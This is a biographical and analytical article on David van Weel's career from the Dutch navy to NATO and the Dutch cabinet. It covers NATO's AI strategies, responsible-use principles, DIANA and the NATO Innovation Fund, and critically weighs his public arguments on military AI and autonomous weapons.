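# David van Weel: career and views on artificial intelligence and security

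## From the navy to the prime minister's office

David van Weel (born in Rotterdam on 4 August 1976) is a Dutch politician, former naval officer and former defence official who has been Minister of Justice and Security since 23 February 2026. He belongs to the VVD, a Dutch conservative-liberal party, and serves in the cabinet of Prime Minister Rob Jetten. From November 2020 to July 2024 he ran NATO's staff division for new technologies, cyberattacks and hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. His connection with military AI dates from those years, when NATO adopted its first strategy on artificial intelligence.

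His present tasks as minister include the police, counterterrorism, cyber security, national crisis management and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV), according to Eerste Kamer's *David van Weel*, the official CV of February 2026 on the website of the Dutch Senate (the Eerste Kamer). He was still minister on 27 November 2026. Before a cabinet meeting that morning, he told reporters that Dilan Yeşilgöz's leadership of the VVD was not in question as far as he was concerned, according to Nieuws.nl's *Partijleiderschap Yeşilgöz staat voor Van Weel niet ter discussie* (2026).

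Eerste Kamer's *CV David van Weel* gives the fullest account of his earlier posts. The Senate received it in June 2024, shortly before he became a minister. The 2026 CV gives the dates of his ministerial posts.

| Dates | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | Officer in training, then naval officer | Royal Netherlands Navy |
| 2004–2012 | Senior policy officer | Ministry of Defence |
| 2012–2014 | Head of the Secretary-General's office | Ministry of Defence |
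| 2014–2016 | Director for International Affairs and Operations | Ministry of Defence |
| August 2016 – November 2020 | Adviser to the prime minister on foreign affairs and defence (in 2019 also G20 sherpa) | Ministry of General Affairs |
| November 2020 – January 2024 | Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges | NATO |
| 2022–2023 | Interim managing director of DIANA, an accelerator for defence technology (alongside his staff post) | NATO |
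| From 2022 | Observer to the board of the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund (alongside his staff post) | NATO Innovation Fund |
| January 2024 – 2 July 2024 | Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber | NATO |
| 2 July 2024 – 5 September 2025 | Minister of Justice and Security | Schoof cabinet |
| 3 June 2025 – 23 February 2026 | Minister of Asylum and Migration (acting until 19 June 2025) | Schoof cabinet |
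| 5 September 2025 – 23 February 2026 | Minister of Foreign Affairs | Schoof cabinet |
| Since 23 February 2026 | Minister of Justice and Security | Jetten cabinet |

The ministerial rows overlap because Van Weel twice took over the portfolio of a colleague who had resigned. An earlier CV, Government of the Netherlands' *David van Weel* (2025), starts his time at the asylum ministry on 19 June 2025, when he was formally appointed. The 2026 version also counts the preceding two weeks, when he was filling in.

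### A minister from outside parliament

Van Weel had never held elected office when he joined the cabinet in July 2024. This is ordinary in the Netherlands, though it would be unusual in Britain, where ministers sit in parliament. Under the Dutch constitution, no one can be a minister and a member of parliament at once, except a minister who has already offered to resign. A coalition party can therefore put forward anyone it trusts, including a mayor or a civil servant. The formateur, the person who assembles a new cabinet, settles the list with the parties, and the king appoints the ministers by royal decree. A majority of the House of Representatives, the elected lower house, can force any minister out by withdrawing its confidence.

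In June 2024 Van Weel introduced himself to the House in a one-page letter, sent through the formateur. He described thirty years of work on security, first at sea, then as an adviser to the leadership of the defence ministry and to the prime minister, and finally near the top of NATO. He wrote that the security side of the justice ministry was an obvious extension of this work. He added that a decaying rule of law had repeatedly fed or caused conflict in the unstable countries he had visited. He also accepted "without reservation" the outline agreement of the four coalition parties, the PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB.

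Van Weel joined the VVD in 2018, when he was already advising a VVD prime minister as a civil servant. His 2026 Eerste Kamer CV lists no party office, past or present. Dick Schoof, the head of the new cabinet, was also a career official and belonged to no party.

### The navy and the defence ministry, 1994–2016

In nearly every post before 2024, Van Weel prepared decisions that other people made, so his influence is hard to measure. The official biographies list his duties and dates, but not what he advised or whether anyone followed his advice.

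He entered the Royal Naval Institute, the Dutch navy's officer school, in 1994, straight from a grammar school in Rotterdam, and trained there for the seagoing branch until 1999. He then served on several frigates, including a year as an exchange officer with the British navy. His last roles aboard were navigation officer and command centre officer. A command centre officer works in the room where a warship's crew combine radar and sonar data and direct the weapons. NATO's biography *David van Weel*, last updated in January 2024, also lists a period ashore on the Defence Staff, where he dealt with the countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

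In 2004 he moved to the Ministry of Defence as a policy officer, and he stayed at that level for eight years. Policy officers write the minister's briefings and letters to parliament. His subjects included personnel policy, policy on the intelligence and security services, and the yearly passage of the defence budget through parliament. He also worked on the mission in Uruzgan, the Afghan province where Dutch troops led an international task force from 2006 to 2010. A dispute over extending that mission brought down the Dutch government in February 2010. The Eerste Kamer CV of 2024 lists Uruzgan as a policy subject and mentions no deployment there, so his work on it should not be counted as field service. NATO's account of these years also includes the Libya operation, nuclear policy and disarmament, and special operations.

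From 2012 to 2014 he headed the office of the Secretary-General, the ministry's most senior civil servant. The office is responsible for supporting and advising ministers and the Secretary-General, and in practice it controls much of the paperwork that reaches them. Over the same period he was secretary of the ministerial committee on replacing the air force's ageing F-16 fighters. The purchase was among the most disputed in Dutch defence, and in September 2013 the government settled on the American F-35. Van Weel's part in that choice is undocumented beyond his title, but a committee secretary normally organises the papers and records the ministers' decision.

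He then served as Director for International Affairs and Operations from 2014 to 2016. He was responsible for Dutch defence policy towards NATO, the European Union and individual partner countries, and for the policy and parliamentary side of military operations. Article 100 of the Dutch constitution obliges the government to inform parliament before it sends forces abroad to uphold the international legal order. The government does this in letters that explain why the troops are going, under what mandate and at what risk. The director's job would have put him close to those letters, though no particular mission from these two years appears in the biographies.

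### Adviser to Mark Rutte, 2016–2020

In August 2016 Van Weel became adviser on foreign affairs and defence to Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The post is a civil service position in the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's own small department. A Dutch prime minister cannot simply give orders to the foreign or defence minister, each of whom runs a ministry and answers separately to parliament. But he speaks for the country at summits and deals directly with other leaders, so he needs an adviser who knows the issues and his counterparts' staff.

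The best outside description of how Van Weel did this job is a 2020 article by the journalist Luis Ayllón in *The Diplomat in Spain*, which placed him in Rutte's inner circle. Ayllón wrote that Van Weel had accompanied Rutte on visits to the White House and kept in close touch with the foreign policy advisers of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. This is evidence of access, but it does not show which of Rutte's positions, if any, began with Van Weel.

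The post seems to have remained important after he left. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, who became an adviser to the prime minister in 2020, was also secretary of the Netherlands' National Security Council, according to Aspen Security Forum's *G.E.W. van Leeuwen*. Van Weel's CVs list no such second role.

They do include one for 2019, when he was also the Dutch sherpa for the G20, the group of major economies. A sherpa is a leader's personal representative, who negotiates the text of a summit declaration with the other sherpas in the months before the leaders meet. The Netherlands is not a member of the G20, but Japan invited it as a guest that year.

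Van Weel got the NATO job after a contest between governments. Antonio Missiroli, an Italian, was leaving as Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, and Spain wanted Elena Gómez Castro, its director general of defence policy, to replace him. On paper she knew NATO better, having been Spain's deputy permanent representative there, but Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, chose Van Weel. Ayllón suggested that defence budgets may have counted. Spain had spent 0.92 percent of its national income on defence the year before and the Netherlands 1.35 percent, against an alliance target of 2 percent. This is a guess by a reporter on the Spanish side, and the article does not give Stoltenberg's reasons. Van Weel took up the post on 1 November 2020.

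### What an Assistant Secretary General can and cannot do

NATO takes no votes. It describes every decision as an agreement by common consent among the member governments. This applies in the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, and in every committee below it. Leo Michel (2024) notes in *FOI Memo 8507*, a paper for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, that the founding treaty explicitly requires unanimity only for inviting new members. The rest is custom, which no government will give up because it protects them all.

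A proposal usually begins with the International Staff, the civilian officials at headquarters, although the Secretary General or any member government can also make one. The officials sound out the national delegations, in committee and in private, and redraft as they learn who objects to what. According to Michel, most of the deciding happens at this stage, before anything reaches the Council. The chair may then circulate the text under a "silence procedure", which gives governments a deadline to object in writing. If none does, the text is agreed. If one "breaks silence", the text normally goes back to the committee. By tradition, NATO does not disclose who objected.

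The arrangement lets a government tolerate a decision it would never vote for. According to Michel, the Greek government stayed silent on the air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, although polls showed that 95 percent of Greeks opposed it, and then kept its own forces out of the combat missions. Consensus can also delay decisions. In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, France, Germany and Belgium held up planning for the defence of Türkiye. Belgium and Germany gave way after several days, once the question had moved to a committee in which France did not take part.

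An Assistant Secretary General works on the staff side of this line. According to NATO's *International Staff*, about 1,000 civilians served on the staff in early 2024, in eight divisions, each headed by an Assistant Secretary General. The staff advise the national delegations, write policy papers, support the committees and follow up on governments' decisions. They owe their allegiance to NATO while they serve, so from November 2020 Van Weel no longer represented the Netherlands. He could propose a subject for discussion, decide how the first draft framed it, broker a compromise and run programmes that governments had already approved, but he could not adopt a policy or commit any country's money or troops. Neither he nor the Secretary General could overrule a member country that objected.

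Van Weel still had real influence, because whoever writes the first draft has a large say in what the governments end up arguing about. Aspen Security Forum's *David van Weel*, a biography from his present term as minister, calls him the founder of both DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. Member governments had to agree to the first and pay for the second, so he can only have founded them in the sense that he and his staff designed them, won the governments over and got the work started. That is a considerable achievement for an official, but it is different from making the decision to create them.

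According to ICCT's *David van Weel*, a biography from before 2024, the division he took over covered cyber and hybrid threats, terrorism, energy security, data policy and what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies, including AI and quantum computing. The division also ran a scientific cooperation programme with partner countries. Van Weel was the Secretary General's main adviser on all of these areas.

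In January 2024 his title changed to Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber, but he kept the same job, with a somewhat different emphasis. NATO's biography of that month lists the alliance's "innovative edge" first among his subjects, adds the protection of undersea cables and pipelines, and no longer mentions terrorism. NATO's staff page still used his old title at the end of March. The renamed division kept its role in AI, and a NATO vacancy notice from later that year, *Officer, Innovation Unit*, describes it as the headquarters' focal point for policy on data and AI.

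NATO separated cyber and innovation not long after Van Weel left. NATO's *International Staff officials* shows that by March 2026 the staff had shrunk to six divisions. His successor, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, was running the division for cyber and digital transformation, while innovation had moved to a division that also covered the defence industry and armaments.

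## NATO's AI strategy and innovation bodies, 2020–2024

AI was only one part of Van Weel's portfolio at NATO. Even within new technologies, it was one of nine NATO priority areas, alongside data, autonomy, quantum technology, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonics, new materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and space.

His staff developed the policies one at a time. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from the division, lists an overall policy on new technologies, an AI strategy and a data policy for 2021, a plan for autonomous systems for 2022, a quantum strategy for 2023 and a biotechnology strategy for 2024. Defence ministers endorsed the overall policy in February 2021, only three months after Van Weel arrived. Policies that need every member government's approval are rarely finished that quickly, so his predecessor probably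 did some of the groundwork.

NATO's most important AI initiatives from these years were the 2021 strategy, the Data and AI Review Board, DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. Van Weel's personal role is clearest at DIANA, which he ran during its start-up phase, and hardest to identify in the wording of the strategy.

### The AI strategy of October 2021

By 2021 some NATO members had their own principles for military AI and others did not. This is a practical problem for an alliance because armies that fight together share data and sometimes equipment, and one country's doubts about another's software can keep a system out of a joint operation.

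NATO's defence ministers approved a common strategy in October 2021, and the alliance released it on 22 October, according to the NATO Library. Van Weel defended it in public that December. The text that NATO published has four aims:

- to set an example in the responsible development and use of military AI;
- to speed up the adoption of AI and make the members' systems work together;
- to protect the alliance's own AI and its ability to innovate;
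- to guard against hostile use of AI by states and other groups.

The first two aims pull against each other, since testing and review take time, and the strategy does not rank them.

The core of NATO's AI strategy is its six Principles of Responsible Use, which member governments committed to follow for any AI they develop or consider deploying. The principles do not change existing legal obligations and are a baseline countries can build on. They apply to every type of AI application, which must include weapons, although the published text never mentions weapons.

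Much of the wording of NATO's principles closely follows an American model, the five principles that the US defence department adopted in February 2020 (reproduced in Johnson and Hanna, 2024, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*). Both lists require "explicit, well-defined" uses, testing over a system's whole life and a way to switch it off. NATO made lawfulness a separate principle. It also loosened the American requirement that "relevant personnel" understand the technology, requiring only that AI be "appropriately understandable", without specifying to whom. Van Weel's division therefore contributed more by helping to get 30 governments to accept one version of the principles than by inventing them.

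### The six principles applied to drone footage

Suppose an air force wants software that scans drone video and labels each vehicle as military or civilian for a human analyst. The details and numbers are invented, but the case is realistic because NATO was already piloting AI for imagery analysis in 2022.

Lawfulness means that the air force must develop and use the software in line with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law "as applicable". An attacker already had a duty, before the strategy, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander could not rely on the label alone if other checks were possible. The words "as applicable" allow for differences between members, because the European countries answer to the European Court of Human Rights, while the United States and Canada do not.

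Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, people must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human must be answerable for the result. The air force would need to settle who approves the software and who may act on its labels. If the software marks a school bus as a troop carrier and a missile hits the bus, the principle does not establish whether the analyst, the commander, or the official who approved the purchase is to blame. It also leaves open whether a person has to check every label before anyone acts on it.

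NATO lists explainability and traceability together, but traceability is much easier to achieve. The air force can keep the footage, the software version and a record of the training images, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened. Explaining why the software chose a label is harder, because image classifiers learn from examples and contain no readable list of rules. In 2024 Nguyen still counted AI's "black box" character among the main challenges for NATO. "Appropriately" understandable could mean that a system offers a confidence score beside each label, or that it needs a full technical account.

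The reliability principle requires a defined use and tests within that use. If the developers trained the software on summer footage shot by day, using it at night over snow is a new use and needs new tests. The principle sets no pass mark, and a good score can mislead. If the software correctly labels 95 percent of both military and civilian vehicles, and a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, it will flag 19 military vehicles as military, but also 49 of the 980 civilian ones. Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, or 28 percent, are military. That may be good enough for deciding where to point the camera next, but using the flagged vehicles as a target list would be disastrous.

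Governability means the software does what its makers intended, and people can notice when it does not and turn it off. If it starts to flag ambulances after an update, somebody needs to spot this and have the authority to stop it. Each country decides how quickly they must act. Switching the software off becomes harder once other systems depend on its labels, for instance to steer the drones.

The last principle, bias mitigation, calls for active steps to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data. A classifier trained on civilian vehicles only from Western Europe might mistake pickup trucks elsewhere for militia vehicles, which could put their drivers at risk. The strategy's examples of bias are gender, ethnicity and personal attributes, which are more relevant to classifying people than vehicles. The strategy does not specify how much bias is acceptable.

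Some of this vagueness probably arose because a firm rule, such as a human check on every target, would have needed every government's consent. The strategy left the detail to later work on standards and testing.

### The Data and AI Review Board

That work fell to the Data and AI Review Board, which defence ministers agreed to establish on 13 October 2022. Each member country nominates one expert from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's founding summary of the board, it is to build trust, turn the principles into usable standards and tools, and give countries a place to compare their practices. The summary also requires that the board's work not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

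The board's first task was to write a certification standard. NATO (2023) announced that the board had met on 7 February to start work and would finish by the end of the year. The standard was to turn the principles into concrete checks, especially for governability, traceability and reliability. It was to be a process standard, certifying how a team works rather than how well its product performs. For the drone software, it might require a record of tests and known failures without setting a limit on the share of ambulances the software may mislabel.

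NATO does not appear to have announced a finished standard by the deadline or since. In May 2024, five months after the deadline, Nguyen listed the board's creation among NATO's milestones but did not list a standard, and described the board as still "translating" the principles. In June 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund still described the board in the terms used in 2022. The board may have completed something for internal use. According to Johnson and Hanna, the US defence department had developed a version of its responsible-AI toolkit for NATO by February 2024. Such a toolkit helps a project team find and record risks, but it is not a certificate.

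Even when finished, the standard would bind few users of military AI, because the board's products are voluntary for member countries, whose armed forces own nearly all of the alliance's weapons and aircraft. NATO's own commands and agencies would have to comply once it is issued. Until then, their project leaders periodically assess themselves against the principles.

Van Weel's division was responsible for AI policy throughout 2023, when the delay began. But he could not instruct the national nominees on the board, and the public documents do not show what delayed the standard.

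### The revised strategy of July 2024

NATO replaced the strategy in July 2024, the month Van Weel became a minister. His division had been preparing the revision while he was still in charge. In slides of 23 May, Nguyen announced it for the Washington summit, "with a focus on accelerating responsible adoption". The published text differs from the first strategy mainly in scope and urgency.

| | October 2021 | July 2024 |
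|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI in general | Also generative AI and large general-purpose models |
| Aims | Four | The same four, with small changes of wording |
| Principles | Six, with definitions | The same six, by name only |
| Desired outcomes | Six | Nine |
| Testing | National test centres under DIANA "could support" NATO | Key elements of an alliance-wide testing system, using DIANA's centres |
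| Hostile use | Sabotage of allied AI; disinformation about military AI | Also AI-driven information operations that could affect elections |

The revised strategy says it is vital for NATO to use the new generative AI tools "as soon as possible", where they apply. It also covers practical concerns missing from the first strategy, such as AI's energy consumption and a possible shortage of good public training data.

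The new strategy calls for "measurable steps" to bring AI into members' forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which NATO sets military targets for each country and reviews its progress. This addition could have more effect than the six principles, because no similar process checks whether countries follow them.

The revised strategy implies that NATO had little in place for testing AI. The alliance had yet to learn which testers, safety bodies and certification services existed, or to develop a first recommendation on good practice. In January 2026, NATO still included adherence to principles of responsible use among the priorities of its digital transformation (NATO, 2026).

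### DIANA

Much of the technology that armies now want comes from small civilian companies. These companies seldom know what military users need, have nowhere to test their products against those needs and struggle with slow procurement, which Van Weel discussed in a 2024 interview. To support them, DIANA publishes military problems, invites companies to propose solutions and helps the best ones develop and test their products.

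NATO leaders agreed to create the DIANA accelerator at their Brussels summit in June 2021, and the North Atlantic Council approved its charter on 1 April 2022. A board of directors from the member countries oversees it, and a managing director runs it. Van Weel was interim managing director until his permanent successor started. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2025), by the alliance's independent auditors, gives the successor's start date as April 2023. The interim job was executive, unlike most of his staff role, but it ended before the first group of companies entered the programme. He later served as the Secretary General's liaison officer for DIANA, according to a biography on the NATO Innovation Fund's website.

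According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), companies in the programme's first phase receive €100,000 each for six months of development. They then compete for a second phase worth up to €300,000, in which they demonstrate the product and look for investors and military buyers. They can use DIANA's network of test centres throughout both phases.

DIANA has grown quickly. Its expenses rose from €9.4 million in 2023 to €24.5 million in 2024. In 2024 it awarded 74 first-phase grants worth €7.4 million, 10 second-phase grants worth €3 million and about €1 million for testing. The 2025 programme had 73 companies, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors*. For 2026, NATO DIANA (2025) announced 150 companies from 24 countries, chosen from over 3,600 proposals. The 2026 programme has 16 accelerator sites and more than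 200 test centres. In September, NATO DIANA (2026) named the 15 companies that would advance to the final phase and receive €300,000 each.

These figures describe activity but do not show how many of the products any army has bought, which is the result DIANA exists to produce. One recent project starts closer to a user. In July 2026 DIANA chose ten companies to build on Maven Smart System NATO, the AI-enabled software of the alliance's operational command.

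The auditors have been DIANA's most specific public critics. Their first complaint was about weak controls over the preparation of accounts in 2022, when Van Weel was interim managing director. The financial controller of NATO's International Staff was handling DIANA's finances at the time, so the fault was not Van Weel's alone. The auditors found the same weakness in the 2023 accounts, in which DIANA misclassified a €22 million interest-free loan from NATO's military headquarters, and again in the 2024 accounts.

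The auditors also found that DIANA had awarded three contracts, all after Van Weel's interim term, without competition or formal approval from its board. Two, for €640,000 and €2.34 million, went to a consortium that prepared and taught the accelerator's curriculum. The third, for up to €1.9 million, went to an American non-profit consultancy. DIANA had told its board that three candidates for challenge manager, a post that involves running its programmes, had declined over pay and living costs. DIANA first argued that the board had been told about the contracts and had not objected. The auditors did not accept silence as approval, and DIANA then agreed to hold competitions and obtain written waivers.

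For 2024, the auditors criticised DIANA's grants. DIANA paid companies in advance, did not ask them to account for the money and had no contractual right to audit them. For test costs, it accepted the companies' own invoices without proof that they had paid the test centre. The auditors warned that this raised the risk of misuse or fraud, but they reported no actual misuse and gave the corrected accounts a clean opinion in both years.

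### The NATO Innovation Fund

A DIANA grant can pay for a prototype but not a factory. The NATO Innovation Fund is meant to provide the larger, longer-term investment that comes next, though companies can receive it without going through DIANA. The fund buys shares in young technology companies and invests in other venture capital funds. Governments provide the capital, and a professional investment team chooses the companies.

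Van Weel was NATO's observer on the board of the NATO Innovation Fund. An observer can speak for NATO's interests but normally has no vote, so the fund's investments should not be counted as his decisions. The fund made its first investments in 2024, while he was still at NATO, backing four venture capital funds and companies working on AI, robotics, space and new materials. Van Weel called this "a tremendous milestone" in a press release that appears in SemiWiki's *NATO Innovation Fund invests 1B to boost AI robotics and space tech*.

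The NATO Innovation Fund is one of the few places where the six principles can affect a company's prospects. Under the *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), the fund's staff assess each company and its technology against the principles before investing, and review both every year. The fund will not back companies whose main activity is making or trading cluster bombs, anti-personnel mines, or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This list does not include autonomous weapons, for which the fund relies on existing international law and on guiding principles that governments have agreed at the United Nations. The strategy does not include the number of companies that have failed the assessment, so it is hard to judge how strict the assessment is.

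The fund's chair, the German investor Klaus Hommels, stepped down in September 2025 after allegations of a potential conflict of interest, Sraders and Pratty (2025) reported in *Nato Innovation Fund chair Klaus Hommels steps down following criticism*. Hommels also leads the venture capital firm Lakestar. That summer, Sraders and Pratty had reported that the fourth of the fund's five founding partners had left and that tension was growing between the fund and its board.

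The fund presented both changes as renewal. In July 2025 the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) said its new team and sharper strategy would help deliver "urgent capabilities". In September it announced that Hommels would move to chair a new advisory council and that the vice chair, Fiona Murray, would head the board. Neither statement substantively answers the conflict-of-interest allegation, at least in its main points. In March 2026 the fund added a president, Ari Kristinn Jónsson, to oversee operations.

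Some critics want the NATO Innovation Fund to invest faster, according to Resilience Media's *100 investors to watch 2026*, which notes that the fund's published portfolio leaves out some investments. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check how fast it invests. The fund is also small compared with the market it hopes to shape. European startups in defence, security and resilience raised $8.7 billion in 2025 alone, according to a count by the fund and the data company Dealroom.

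On 21 November 2026, Canada became the 25th member country to back the NATO Innovation Fund and the first in North America, according to *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026) by Canada's Department of National Defence. The United States remains outside the fund. Canada had declared its intention to join in 2023, according to Dina's *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (2026). Its €64.59 million takes total commitments past €1.1 billion. Venture capital funds usually need about a decade to show whether their investments have paid off, so this fund's financial success can't be judged for years.

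## His arguments about military AI

Van Weel has consistently argued that democracies must use AI in defence under rules, but he has said much less about what those rules should forbid. He made his fullest statements on three occasions. On 7 December 2021 he presented NATO's new AI strategy in a webinar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on the presentation. In May 2024, shortly before he left NATO, he gave an interview on military innovation, which appeared that September as Hawser's *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?* (2024). On 13 November 2025, as outgoing foreign minister, he gave the speech *How to trust AI on the battlefield* (2025) in Eindhoven.

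### Steam engines and tanks

In the webinar, Van Weel dismissed the idea of keeping AI entirely out of defence. He compared it to reserving the steam engine for commerce or refusing to supply the military with electricity. The comparison implies that AI is a general technology with uses in almost everything an armed force does. Many of those uses are undramatic, and the examples he gave from Ukraine in 2025 included analysing satellite images, processing drone footage and organising the armed forces more efficiently.

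In the 2025 speech, van Weel also warned that Britain and France had invented the tank during the First World War but failed to think through its use, while Germany worked out how to use it and benefited in its Blitzkrieg campaigns. This account is simplified, because Britain formed an experimental mechanised force in 1927, and in 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, some with thicker armour. Germany's advantage came largely from radios, training and massing tanks with air support. The example supports his point that inventing a technology is not enough, but it also suggests that buying AI quickly would not guarantee an advantage.

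Neither analogy is an argument against banning particular weapons. States have banned weapons before without giving up the underlying technology. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before such weapons were in wide use. Armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Similarly, a government could use AI to sort satellite images and still renounce weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

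In 2021, van Weel set aside what he called "the killer robot discussion." He did not argue, as he could have, that autonomy is harder to ban than a blinding laser because a software update might add it to an ordinary drone and inspectors might never notice.

### Drone swarms, real and supposed

His stronger argument was that NATO needs AI for defence. Without it, he said, NATO could not stop swarms of drones that use AI to act together against a city or its water supply. He accepted that governments should regulate military AI, but warned them not to "over-regulate" before they knew they could defend themselves within the rules.

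He had a point. If 40 drones reached a power station within one minute, an operator who had to approve every shot would have 1.5 seconds for each, while software can track all 40 at once. Companies are already selling such defences. Rostampour (2025) reported in *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* that Ukraine would receive a French-made, AI-guided "drone wall" to intercept Russian munitions.

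But a ban can include an exception for this. A weapon that fires only at incoming drones above one power station during an attack poses a much smaller risk to civilians than one that searches a town for people. The swarm argument is a good reason to permit the first weapon but has little bearing on the second.

In a 2025 speech, Van Weel cited "the incursion into Belgian airspace by AI-controlled drones" as proof that AI was already affecting traditional security policy. There is no public evidence that AI controlled any drone over Belgium, and it is uncertain how many of the reported drones existed.

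On the day van Weel spoke, *Unexplained drone flights fray nerves in Belgium* (Demeestere and Anton, 2025) described the flights as unexplained. Theo Francken, the Belgian defence minister, thought the flights near the Kleine-Brogel air base were coordinated but said he did not know who was behind them. According to DW, he also said that a jammer had failed to stop a drone there. A drone that navigates by itself can keep flying without a radio link, so the failure is consistent with AI control, but it is equally consistent with a jammer tuned to the wrong frequency or a mistaken sighting.

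Later checks made the claim look weaker. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reviewed about 60 reports from 11 European countries and found confirmed Russian drones in only four incidents, none of them in Belgium, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). In April 2026 the Flemish broadcaster VRT said it had found no evidence of hostile drones over Belgian bases and airports. Prosecutors had 29 open files on about 40 incidents but had reached no firm conclusions, according to sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026). A video that Francken had shared of a supposed large drone actually showed a police helicopter.

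The Belgian defence ministry still defended the link to Russia, citing the security services, who considered it "the most plausible hypothesis", according to The Brussels Times' *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan* (2026). Drones may still have flown, despite the lack of proof. Most air monitoring systems are unfit to detect them, as ACLED's *Europe and Central Asia Overview* (2025) notes, so investigators usually have to rely on what people thought they saw. Van Weel's own government has since become more careful. In a March 2026 memo on the Dutch parliament's website, officials referred to the airport sightings as "(vermeende)", meaning alleged.

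### Principles that someone can check

"Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," Van Weel said in the webinar. He wanted developers to build NATO's six principles into a system from the first idea to delivery, and he expected test centres to check the result. He hoped that if 30 democracies held industry to the same standards, the rest of the world might eventually adopt them.

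This was his most demanding argument because it gave outsiders a way to judge NATO. The alliance has fallen short by that measure, since it has not yet announced the certification standard it promised for 2023. The Netherlands is not much further along. In May 2026 the government told parliament that it endorsed NATO's principles and that the defence ministry was still studying how to verify and validate military AI, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026).

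Van Weel also told people who distrust military AI that "we are a trusted user", because all the allies subscribe to democratic values. A speech he gave four years later included a counterexample involving the tax authority of a stable democracy. He said the Netherlands had "learned the hard way" that AI can damage the right to equal treatment, when an algorithm wrongly profiled recipients of childcare benefits as fraudsters.

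The algorithm was only part of that scandal. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges for a harsh law and the way they applied it. The injustice continued for years even though people were involved at every stage. This suggests that having a human involved in military AI decisions does not ensure that anyone will catch the machine's mistakes either.

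### Slow procurement

In a 2024 interview with Hawser, Van Weel discussed why armed forces no longer lead in technology. He said governments had cut research funding and left universities and private investors to fill the gap, which they did for a global commercial market in which "defence is not top of mind". Armed forces, meanwhile, had kept buying as they always had. By his figures, they take about ten years to decide on a fighter jet, frigate or tank, another 10 to 15 to introduce it, and then use it for 25 to 40 years, a total of 45 to 65 years from the start of planning to retirement.

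He wanted to keep such equipment but add a second, faster track for cheap products such as the drones in Ukraine, which forces would "procure today, use tomorrow, and then throw away in six months". To pay for them, governments would have to stop committing their whole defence budgets 15 years ahead. He thought culture would be harder to change than procedure, though he noted that allied forces in Afghanistan had adapted quickly to roadside bombs.

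Van Weel did not explain how a product bought today and used tomorrow would pass the checks he had called for in 2021. Speed also has a financial cost, as Belgium's reaction to the supposed drones illustrates. Francken rushed through a €50 million anti-drone plan without a normal public tender and against the advice of the state's finance inspectors. VRT calculated that the ministry had paid about €7.8 million for 300 interceptor drones worth about €1.8 million. The ministry rejected the comparison because its price included control consoles, ammunition and training, and Francken said he had followed the legal procedure for urgent purchases. Even if the ministry is right about the price, it bought the equipment before anyone had established what the threat was.

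In 2025 Van Weel cited Ukraine as a model of speed, saying it had used AI to cut procurement times for defence equipment from two years to "just a few days". He gave no source and did not say which equipment he meant. The figure is believable for small drones, which Ukrainian units can order through online marketplaces, but much of the time saved probably comes from letting units choose their own equipment and skip layers of approval. It is not believable for an air-defence system that takes more than a few days to build. The claim is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do. IO+'s *Netherlands to draft an AI strategy to shape global governance* (2025) repeated this claim and the one about Belgium without questioning either.

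### Human interaction and human control

Van Weel's slogan in the 2025 speech was that the Netherlands wanted to "accelerate safely". He complained that Brussels sometimes acted like "a Silicon Valley of regulation", and asked for rules focused enough to leave room for innovation and strict enough to keep it ethical. His one example of such a rule was that "there must always be interaction between humans and machines". *Minister at Evoluon*, an article in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, noted that he gave no concrete answer to the question in the speech's title.

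An operator who approves every target the software proposes, with no time or information to reject one, is interacting with the machine without controlling it. The Dutch government had already addressed this problem in April 2024 in a paper for the United Nations, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*. The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack a target after activation without further human intervention. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a human intervenes but the input is "merely nominal".

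The Dutch government wants a binding international ban on any of these weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects a human cannot reasonably predict and control. The ban could cover a system that can change its own goal without human approval. For the rest, the government wants regulation that preserves "a certain level" of human judgment and control. People would exercise much of this control before an attack, through legal reviews, testing, training, and limits on the targets, the area and the duration of use. This would allow a fast defence against a swarm, because people would set the defence's limits in advance.

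Campaigners want a firmer standard. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told diplomats in Geneva that accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control". The Kingdom of the Netherlands (2019) once used the same phrase. The phrase "a certain level" is vaguer, and the Dutch government says the level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

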